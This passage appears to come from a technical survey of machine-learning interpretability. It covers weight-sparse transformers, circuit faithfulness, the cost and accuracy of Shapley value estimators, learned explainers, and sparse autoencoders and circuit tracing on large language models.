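*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) uses a similar penalty for local explanations such as LIME's. It penalises a network for being hard to approximate with a simple surrogate near the training examples. The penalty made the explanations considerably more faithful and stable and slightly improved the network's accuracy. Another version of the paper, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), reports that fidelity improved by at least 25% on standard tabular datasets and a medical task.

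Penalizing roughness can improve accuracy if the network would otherwise fit noise. It is less likely to help where the complicated behaviour is useful, as it seems to be for the superconductivity data.

### Language models with few connections

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are too large for a small decision tree to imitate. OpenAI researchers have instead tried to simplify the computation inside the transformer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest, which were most of the weights, to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

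Setting most of a model's weights to zero greatly reduces its description length. A model with a billion weights at 8 bits each takes 8 billion bits. If only a million of the weights are non-zero, it takes about 11 million bits to specify which ones they are and 8 million for their values. The total is about 0.2% of the original. Both models have the same number of weights, including zeros.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do each task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. In a sparse model, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

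The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later part of the network finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The complete model made these errors, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

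But the circuits describe only part of what their components do. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections its components have to the rest of the network. The bracket circuit's components have 283 such connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced that circuit without examples of the task. They took about a day to interpret each circuit by hand.

Sparsity makes models much less capable. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues offset this by making the model wider, which improved both its predictions and its circuits. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse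 models will probably never match the most capable models.

According to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with a translation between their internal signals at each layer. In two tests, changing a signal in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model shifted the dense model's prediction in the expected direction. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

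Another approach keeps all the weights but limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To test whether the neurons were understandable, they had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. The language model then used the description to predict which of 20 other texts would activate the neuron.

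The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, where chance is 50%. The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons per layer, so limiting activity also makes a model less efficient, though it seems to do so much less than removing weights. The model is tiny, so it is uncertain whether the same would hold for a large one.

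Most of what remains in a weight-sparse model is still unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for where each weight matters, such as after verbs of speaking. They accepted a rule only if, on new text, it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect and the places it excluded accounted for at most 25%.

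By this standard, 15% of the non-zero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues had a simple, reliable rule. In a second pair of models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity thus made a weight about six times as likely to have such a rule, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model had none.

### Simple circuits in models that are not simple

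Removing weights from a trained network has a different effect from training it with few weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained the rest. The classifier lost only a few percentage points of accuracy at 70% and about twenty at 90%. Its weights became more modular: they divided more cleanly into groups with few connections between them.

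Zhang then looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced the network's decisions about each class, such as whether an image shows an alligator. In the original network, these circuits contained on average about 11,000 of the 74,160 parts (15%). The circuits in the pruned networks were slightly larger.

The pruned circuits did contain 3 to 9 times fewer connections, but only because pruning had removed connections throughout the model, which leaves fewer connections even in a circuit with the same number of parts. A low number of connections is therefore weak evidence that a decision has become simpler. The sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues found is also a reduction in the number of connections.

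Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted the parts of each circuit instead of the connections. On two of three language tasks, weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The measured benefit of sparse training is therefore not entirely a result of counting connections.

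But Drori also found that the search for small circuits can produce circuits the model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a nonsense task the model had not learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The normal task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 parts. The search can make parts of the model do something new by switching off the right set of other parts.

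Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. In such sentences, a circuit can find the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first strategy works when both names have the same gender. On sentences of that kind, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. Those circuits were small and accurate on the sentences used to find them, but they described a different strategy from the model's.

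One cause is a step in the network that rescales its signals. When the search removes most parts, the total signal becomes weaker and this step amplifies what is left, so a few parts can produce an effect that normally takes many. Drori kept the rescaling at its original level, which made the circuits much larger. They also generalised better in one model but worse in another, so the rescaling can't be the only problem. Drori usually set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations, which may give larger but more faithful circuits.

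Explanations of ordinary models can likewise look simpler than the computation they describe. A transcoder is a readable substitute for part of a network, trained to give the same outputs while using only a few features at a time. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logic model whose workings are known to test a transcoder that spans several layers. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers, which made the explanation simpler than the model only by leaving out the intermediate steps.

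Researchers can measure such errors in a model that is simple by design. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder to imitate one layer of their sparse model, and gave it the right number of features and the right number active at a time. Its squared error was only 1% of the squared magnitude of the layer's outputs. But when they matched each neuron's contribution to the most similar one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder closely reproduced the layer's outputs without fully recovering the parts that produce them.

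## Measurements of running time against accuracy

More computing time removes only part of the error in an explanation. The model 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂ has Shapley values of 4 and 3 at (1, 1), and a program that estimates them from a few random samples might return 4.3 and 2.7. The difference is estimation error, which shrinks as the program takes more samples. But someone who used the exact values to predict how flipping x₁ changes the output would still be wrong. This second error comes from the additive form of the explanation, so more computing time does not reduce it.

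Papers on faster Shapley methods usually report only estimation error, not how far the explanation is from the model. A method with a tenth of the usual estimation error may therefore give an explanation that is hardly closer to the model. In this section, complexity means the number of features and the strength of the interactions between them. Stronger interactions increase both kinds of error.

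### The price of precision

The simplest estimate uses random orders of the features. For each order, the program starts with no known features, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output, which is that feature's marginal contribution. The estimate for each feature is its average contribution over many orders. With 50 features, one order takes 51 model calls, where a call means computing v(J) for one set J.

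If a feature's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error after n orders is 0.5/√n. A hundred orders give a standard error of 0.05 and take 5,100 calls, or 51 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders, or 510,000 calls and 85 minutes. Each extra decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as long. If every call also averages over 100 background examples at 10 milliseconds each, the 85-minute run takes almost six days.

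A rougher estimate may be enough to show that one factor matters far more than another. But if two factors have Shapley values of 0.32 and 0.30, a refusal notice based on estimates with a standard error of 0.05 can easily list them in the wrong order.

The standard deviation of a feature's contribution across orders depends on its interactions with other features. Without interactions, each feature contributes the same amount in every order, so a single order gives the exact Shapley values. In the two-feature model, x₁ contributes 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so the standard deviation is 1. Doubling the interaction would double the standard deviation and quadruple the number of orders needed for the same precision. The number of layers in a network affects the running time only if it makes each call slower or changes the interactions.

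### KernelSHAP and paired samples

In a random order, each call helps to measure the contributions of at most two features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every call to estimate all the values at once. It draws random sets of features, computes the model's output for each, and fits a linear function to the results by least squares. A set of ℓ features out of d has the weight

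1 / [ℓ(d − ℓ) · C(d, ℓ)]

where C(d, ℓ) is the number of sets of that size. The function must match the output exactly when no features are known and when all are. If the regression includes every possible set, its coefficients are the exact Shapley values.

In the two-feature model, the output is 0 with no known features, 3 with x₁ alone, 2 with x₂ alone and 7 with both. The two coefficients must add up to 7, and the least-squares solution is 4 and 3. These are the exact Shapley values, so the estimation error is zero. However, the fitted linear function doesn't capture the interaction between the features, and it returns 4 and 3 for the single features where the model returns 3 and 2.

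Many implementations sample each set of features together with its complement, the set of all other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why this usually helps in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. In the formula for any feature's Shapley value, the outputs for a set and its complement have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the pair affects the value only through the difference between its two outputs, which paired sampling measures directly.

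Pairing an order with its reverse has a similar effect. A feature that comes before its partner in one order comes after it in the other, so on average it receives half of their interaction. In the example, x₁ contributes 3 and 5, which average to its Shapley value of 4. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, averaging one order and its reverse gives the exact values for all features. With 50 features this takes about 100 calls, or one second. Fumagalli and colleagues report that Mayer and Wüthrich proved a corresponding result for KernelSHAP in 2025.

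### Fitting something richer than a line

Newer estimators fit a more flexible surrogate to the sampled outputs and calculate the surrogate's Shapley values. Boosted trees are a natural choice because TreeSHAP computes their Shapley values quickly. But if the trees cannot reproduce the target model, the estimates may remain wrong however many times the model is called.

RegressionMSR, one of these methods, corrects for the part of the output that the trees miss. Another, OddSHAP, uses the trees only to find important interactions and then fits a regression that includes them. Fumagalli and colleagues, who developed OddSHAP, tested such methods with roughly 100 calls per feature. On a language model that classifies film reviews, uncorrected trees had a mean squared error of 0.00036, against 0.000031 for RegressionMSR. Even LeverageSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP with better sampling, had a lower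 error than the uncorrected trees, at 0.000077.

The tests also included a method that saves computing by assuming there are no interactions among five or more features. On a tree model of cancer data, its squared error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. On the film reviews it was about 35 times OddSHAP's, and on an image network about 40 times. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute the difference to high-order interactions, which were negligible in the tree models but not in the neural networks.

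### Accuracy for a given number of calls

The most recent comparison, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), tested seven estimators on 15 prediction tasks with 13 to 111 features, explaining 30 predictions for each task. The paper's own method, also called ShapleyOG, chooses which feature sets to evaluate as it runs. It uses a Gaussian process to predict the model's output for sets it has not tried, then runs the model on the pair of sets expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

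The table shows the typical size of the error relative to the exact Shapley values for six of the methods. The film-review task has 14 features, and the crime task, which uses a boosted-tree model, has 101.

| Method | Reviews, 256 calls | Reviews, 8,192 calls | Crime, 256 calls | Crime, 8,192 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 31% | 5.6% | 28% | 4.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 18% | 1.4% | 45% | 5.7% |
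| LeverageSHAP | 15% | 0.9% | 25% | 1.9% |
| RegressionMSR | 15% | 0.5% | 36% | 6.3% |
| OddSHAP | 16% | 0.6% | 26% | 1.2% |
| ShapleyOG | 14% | 0.5% | 8% | 0.7% |

The formula predicts that 32 times as many calls will reduce the error of the random orders by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. The measured factors are close to this, at 5.6 on the reviews and 6.1 on the crime data. Most of the other methods improve faster. On the reviews, though, 8,192 calls cover half of the 16,384 possible sets, so twice as many calls would give the exact values. KernelSHAP's results would probably be better with paired samples, which it did not use in this comparison.

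ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget on all five tasks with 64 or more features. On tasks with at most 20 features, the best method varied. LeverageSHAP was best on forest fire data at 256 calls. At 8,192 calls, OddSHAP was best on census data and RegressionMSR was best on one of the image classifiers.

Counting calls ignores the time an estimator spends on its own calculations. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) defends the practice by arguing that running times depend on the implementation, model calls usually take most of the time, and a provider may charge for each call. But an estimator's own calculations can take far longer than the model calls. ShapleyOG's predecessor, ShaplEIG, spent about 18 hours on its own calculations for 2,048 calls on the crime data. ShapleyOG took less than a minute and was about as accurate.

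ShapleyOG is slow even when the model is fast, because its own calculations take most of the time. With around 100 features and 8,192 model calls, these calculations take about a quarter of an hour, while the calls take 82 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. At that speed, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. When each call takes a tenth of a second or more, Rundel and colleagues find that ShapleyOG is more accurate than the other methods for the same total time, at least up to a few thousand calls.

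### Checking estimates on neural networks

For tasks with many features, such comparisons usually use tree models, because TreeSHAP can compute their exact values. The ranking of estimators may be different for neural networks. Boetius and colleagues tested estimators on networks with too many features for ordinary enumeration. They computed the exact values with their own algorithm, which calculates upper and lower bounds for whole groups of feature sets. LeverageSHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but the accuracy of the tree-based method TreeMSR varied greatly between datasets.

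Exact computation can also be faster than checking an estimate. For a network that classifies mushrooms, the exact algorithm took 25 seconds. A single run of KernelSHAP with as many samples as fitted in memory took only about 3.5 seconds, but it gives no indication of its error. Repeating it 100 times to find out took 346 seconds.

The limits can also tighten much faster than sampling error shrinks. The table gives the time needed to bring the limits within a given percentage of the network's output for mushroom classifiers with different activation functions or architectures. A ResNet is a network with shortcuts between layers.

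| Network | Within 10% | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 17 s | 20 s | 24 s | 25 s |
| Swish | 18 s | 35 s | 56 s | 70 s |
| tanh | 19 s | 37 s | 61 s | 670 s |
| ResNet | 72 s | 135 s | 188 s | 199 s |

Each extra decimal place of accuracy at most doubles the running time here, whereas with random orders it multiplies the time by a hundred. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and the algorithm can stop dividing a group of sets once the network is linear on it. Swish and tanh curves are never exactly linear, which probably explains why networks that use them take longer. So a smoother network, which is easier to explain with gradients, can take longer to explain exactly with Shapley values.

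These networks are small, and the advantage does not hold on every dataset. On breast-cancer data with 30 features, the algorithm took 49 seconds to get within 10% and 322 seconds to get within 1%, and did not reach the exact values within ten minutes.

### Explainers that learn from other explainers

A company that has to explain millions of predictions can train a second network to produce the explanations. *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller, 2021) motivates this with a calculation about energy use. Training a classifier on 100,000 texts, ten times over, takes about 2 million passes through the network. Estimating Shapley values for one text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) from 20 random orders takes 10,240 passes. After about 195 explanations, explaining the classifier has taken more passes than training it.

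In one experiment, networks about the same size as the classifiers learned to predict the attributions that an expensive method would give, so each new explanation needed only one pass through the network. The test used about 10,000 pairs of sentences, and the classifier judged whether one sentence in each pair contradicted or followed from the other. An expensive sampling method took 48 hours to explain these judgments, and the learned explainer took about two minutes.

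The comparison leaves out the time needed to prepare the explainer. Producing the training examples took over 600 hours of computing, and the training itself took up to another seven. The sampling method could produce about 125,000 explanations in that time, so a company that needs fewer would save no time by training the explainer unless it also had another use for the training examples.

The learned explainer was trained on estimates from only 20 random orders, and Schwarzenberg and colleagues measured its error against estimates of the same kind, not against exact values. On the sentence pairs, the sampling method needed more than 10 orders to get closer to these estimates than the learned explainer did. If each run used its own random orders, the noise in the estimates adds equally to both errors, so the learned explainer should be about as close to the exact values as sampling with 10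 or 11 orders. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that is an error of roughly 0.15.

Some errors reversed the sign of a word's contribution. In one example, the slower method gave "running" a positive score and the learned explainer gave it a negative one. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the explainer had learned what such words usually contribute and applied this to a case where it was wrong. This is a serious weakness because a local explanation should describe the case at hand. They advise against learned explainers for critical uses where an explanation must have guaranteed properties.

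FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, avoids preparing target explanations by training the explainer directly on a weighted least-squares loss like KernelSHAP's. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found that very rough targets are also good enough. If a target equals the exact value plus random noise that averages zero, then on average

(squared error against the target) = (squared error against the exact value) + (variance of the noise)

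The explainer cannot affect the last term, so the best explainer for the noisy targets is also the best one for the exact values. But if the targets are systematically biased, the explainer learns the bias. Consistent with this, explainers in the experiments learned well from KernelSHAP and random orders but poorly from SGD-Shapley, a faster estimator with a known bias.

Covert and colleagues divided photographs into 196 patches and trained an explainer on KernelSHAP estimates. The explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although its training targets used about a tenth as many. For the same total computation, including training, it also had a lower error than running KernelSHAP separately on each image, in datasets of 250 to 10,000 images. FastSHAP was about as accurate as the explainer for the same amount of computation.

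These errors are measured against KernelSHAP with a million samples, because exact values for 196 patches were infeasible to compute. That reference is much more precise than an estimate from 20 random orders, but it also has some error. Covert and colleagues also note that it is hard to know in advance how much computation a given accuracy will require. Someone who doubts a sampled explanation can run the sampling for longer, but running a learned explainer again gives the same answer.

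### Long texts with few important interactions

Explaining a long text takes many model runs, even with only a few samples per word. SPEX needs roughly 38,000 runs to find the important interactions among 1,000 words, which takes over six minutes at 10 milliseconds per run and more than ten hours at one second per run. Kang and colleagues based SPEX on a 2014 algorithm that failed on all their problems until they modified it. They leave a theoretical analysis of their version to future work.

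*ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor to SPEX, aims to use fewer model calls. It fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on sampled inputs and extracts the largest interactions from the trees, which takes no further model calls. OddSHAP uses ProxySPEX to search for interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues gave OddSHAP 10,000 model calls and found that a regression with about 1,000 terms, most of them interactions, reduced the squared error of the Shapley values at least sixfold compared with a regression without interactions, and 62-fold on the cancer data. Adding too many terms raised the error again because the regression began to fit noise.

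The uncorrected trees that did badly on the film reviews are equivalent to ProxySPEX with all its interactions kept. Across eight tasks, these trees had an average rank of 5.0 among the eleven methods, compared with 1.5 for OddSHAP. So trees are more useful for finding interactions than for measuring their size. These tasks had at most 101 features, and it is much harder to check how accurate the estimates are for a text of 1,000 words.

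In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), interaction estimates based on trees or on linear models with interaction terms beat all the existing methods, often by several orders of magnitude. Correcting for the surrogate's misfit improved the estimates further when there were fewer than 30 features, or when there were more features and enough calls to the model. With many features and too few calls, the correction could make the estimates worse.

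### Cheap methods that are also exact

Models with few interactions are not the only ones with cheap exact explanations. Suppose that v(J) is a product with one factor uⱼ for each known feature j. Such a model can have strong interactions among all its features, but the sum over sets in the Shapley formula reduces to one integral per feature:

φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ Π (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt

where the product runs over all features except i. The function inside the integral is a polynomial of degree d − 1, and a standard method of numerical integration gives its exact integral from its values at d/2 points, rounded up. For 50 features, 25 points replace about 10¹⁵ sets.

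Fewer points are often enough. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing a number of points that is guaranteed to keep the error within a given limit. Rundel and colleagues needed similar integrals for a task with 1,024 features. Using 8 points instead of 514 changed the results only by rounding errors and cut that part of the computation from 12 minutes to 14 seconds.

The ten-feature model that returns 1 only when every feature is +1 has this form. At the input where all ten are +1, each known feature doubles the chance that the output is 1, so every factor is 2, and the product is multiplied by a constant of 1/1,024. The integral gives each feature a Shapley value of 1,023/10,240, or about 0.1. The calculation takes one line of arithmetic and has no estimation error. But even the best additive explanation of that model accounts for only about 1% of the variance in its output.

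## Measurements on large language models

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs. For language models, researchers also try to simplify their internal computation. They can test a simplification by putting it into the network and measuring how much worse the network then predicts text. In this section, model complexity means the number of layers and parameters.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer to predict the next token. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's list separately. A neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

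### Activations as sums of features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few parts from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here x̂ approximates the activations x, and b is a fixed list of numbers. Each direction dᵢ is a list of the same length, and zᵢ is its strength for the current token. Researchers call the directions features, although they are not inputs like income or debt. From many examples, the autoencoder learns the directions and a rule for computing the strengths. It sets all but a few strengths to zero. A dictionary may contain millions of features, of which perhaps a hundred are active at a time. People interpret a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

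A sparse autoencoder represents the activations at one point in the network. The transcoders described earlier instead approximate the computation from an MLP's input to its output. Inserting either one into the network produces a replacement model.

The approximation error has two common measures. One is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between x and x̂ as a share of the variance of x, or 1 − R². The other is the rise in prediction loss when the network continues from x̂ instead of x. The two can disagree because a small reconstruction error may affect the parts of x that later layers use.

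### One layer of GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design, taken five sixths of the way through each network. They trained the largest GPT-4 autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of text.

They fitted a formula to the reconstruction errors for GPT-4. With 32 active features it comes to about

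0.20 + 1.49 / n^0.163

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but slowly: halving it takes about 70 times as many features. The first term stays. With more active features, both the error and the floor are lower:

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
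| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor. One possible reason for it is that part of the activations is noise, which no dictionary can compress. The floor is a trend in their experiments, not an absolute limit. They point out that an infinitely large dictionary could contain every possible list of activations, so a single active feature could reproduce any of them exactly. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, because it would only be a lookup table.

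The effect on GPT-4's predictions looks small or large depending on the scale. An older measure compares the rise in loss from using the autoencoder's approximation with the rise from setting all the activations to zero. The 16-million-feature autoencoder scores 98.2%, but setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor approximation scores well. If the loss were 2 normally and 12 with zeros, for example, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18.

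Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the increase in loss by the compute needed to train a model with the same loss from scratch. Rewriting GPT-4's activations at a single point, with all its layers still in place, raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

These figures also leave out the step from features to words. To test that step on the much smaller GPT-2, Gao and colleagues described each feature by a list of short text patterns and used the patterns to predict its strength. With the predicted strengths, the network performed better than a model based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, which is a weak baseline. They also warn that scores for written descriptions can be too high. For example, an earlier scoring method gave a high score to the description "stop" for a feature that responds only to phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop".

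With the number of active features fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 series needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This may be because larger models usually have longer lists of activations, so the same 32 features have to reproduce more numbers, rather than because larger models have subtler concepts.

### The error that larger dictionaries leave

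If a dictionary has no feature for legal French, for example, the autoencoder will miss that part of the activations whenever legal French occurs. The missing part lies along one direction, so a linear formula could predict it from the original activations, and a larger dictionary could include it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used this idea to divide the error into a linearly predictable part and a nonlinear remainder. They examined 329 existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

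The linear formula explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error, and less for larger dictionaries. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear remainder accounted for about the same share of the activations' variance even as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. That share fell somewhat in other layers, though there were fewer autoencoders to compare. The remainder raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

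Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error does not consist of features the autoencoder has yet to learn. New autoencoders trained on each kind of error left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained, a modest difference. Stronger evidence is that the nonlinear error was hard to reduce. A better method of choosing the active features lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error, and features from earlier parts of the network predicted only 4% to 14% of it. Allowing more active features per token did reduce it, but that makes each explanation longer.

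### Tracing one answer through the network

An autoencoder at one point in a network does not show how the network gets from a question to an answer. To try to show this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, March 2025) replaced all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers used up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

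The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%. Excluding the easiest tokens probably lowered the figure, but it was probably also raised by the exclusion of the original's mistakes. The replacement kept the original attention layers, and replacing those too could lower the agreement further.

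Errors build up in the replacement model because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs, unlike those in the transcoder's training data. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the original model's at every layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the corrections would produce it even with a very bad transcoder.

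An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the likely outputs and the corrections, which are called error nodes. The weight of an arrow between two features is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the connection between them, and the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph shows how much the unexplained part matters but not where it came from.

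Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a path from Dallas features through Texas features to the answer "Austin", alongside a more direct path. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence than the exact match, because the corrections cannot produce it.

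A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes. (Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, so they use a quick rule.) A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from tokens and features rather than from error nodes, with removed nodes counted as errors. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report:

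| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 27 nodes far more easily than 236, but the unexplained share rises from 13% to 42%.

The arrows predict the effects of small interventions fairly well. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reproduced the activations better.

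Some graphs may also be simpler than the computation they represent. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the original model does use the chain, the graph omits it, much as in the small logic model described earlier.

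Lindsey and colleagues estimate that, by their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method failed on a prompt that asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. Haiku answered "B", and the graph attributed this to a feature for text that follows "(B)". The model's recognition of 1945 as correct depended on attention, which the method does not explain. The method also failed on a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

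People can also misread the features. Ameisen and colleagues checked features for adding two numbers below 100 on all 10,000 possible inputs, and found that they had mislabelled some by relying on text examples alone. They had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Such mistakes are harder to find in subjects where nobody can list every case, and the completeness score does not reflect them.

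The transcoders' reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features in total and an average of 235 active per token, compared with 88. Both differences should lower Haiku's error, so its higher figure fits the earlier finding that larger models are harder to reconstruct. But the comparison is uneven, because the two models had different kinds of training and the researchers penalised active features differently. The test on the GPT-4 series is much fairer, because it used the same design, relative layer and number of active features. However, it measured only reconstruction error at one layer, so it does not show whether a replacement model loses more performance when the original is larger.

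### The cost of training the tools

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours (nine days) on a single H100 data-centre chip. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours (more than five months). Model size explains only part of this 18-fold difference in computation, because the larger run also has 2.5 times as many features and uses three times as much training text.

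The same transcoder can be reused for every later prompt. Each graph then requires computation proportional to the number of active features, plus people's time to label and group them. Transcoders can also be trained on much less data than the roughly 16 billion tokens used for the largest Haiku transcoder. The company Goodfire, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, trained transcoders for GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens.

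Reducing the error further soon requires much more computation. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder with n features grew roughly as n^0.65, and the computation per token is about proportional to n. If these trends continued, going from 16.8 million features to 1.2 billion would take about a thousand times as much computation. With 32 active features, this increase would lower the reconstruction error from 30% to 25%.

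### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

The scrambled malware request suggests that an approximation can be much worse on unusual text than on ordinary text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this in small models where they controlled which inputs were new. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open.

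The model uses attention, in which each token has two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best fit its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in the second layer by keeping only the directions along which they varied most in a sample of training data. This is a common first step in interpreting a network.

With four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original had learned.

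Another simplification made each token attend only to its best match. The simplified model agreed well with the original except on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. A person relying on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those sequences.

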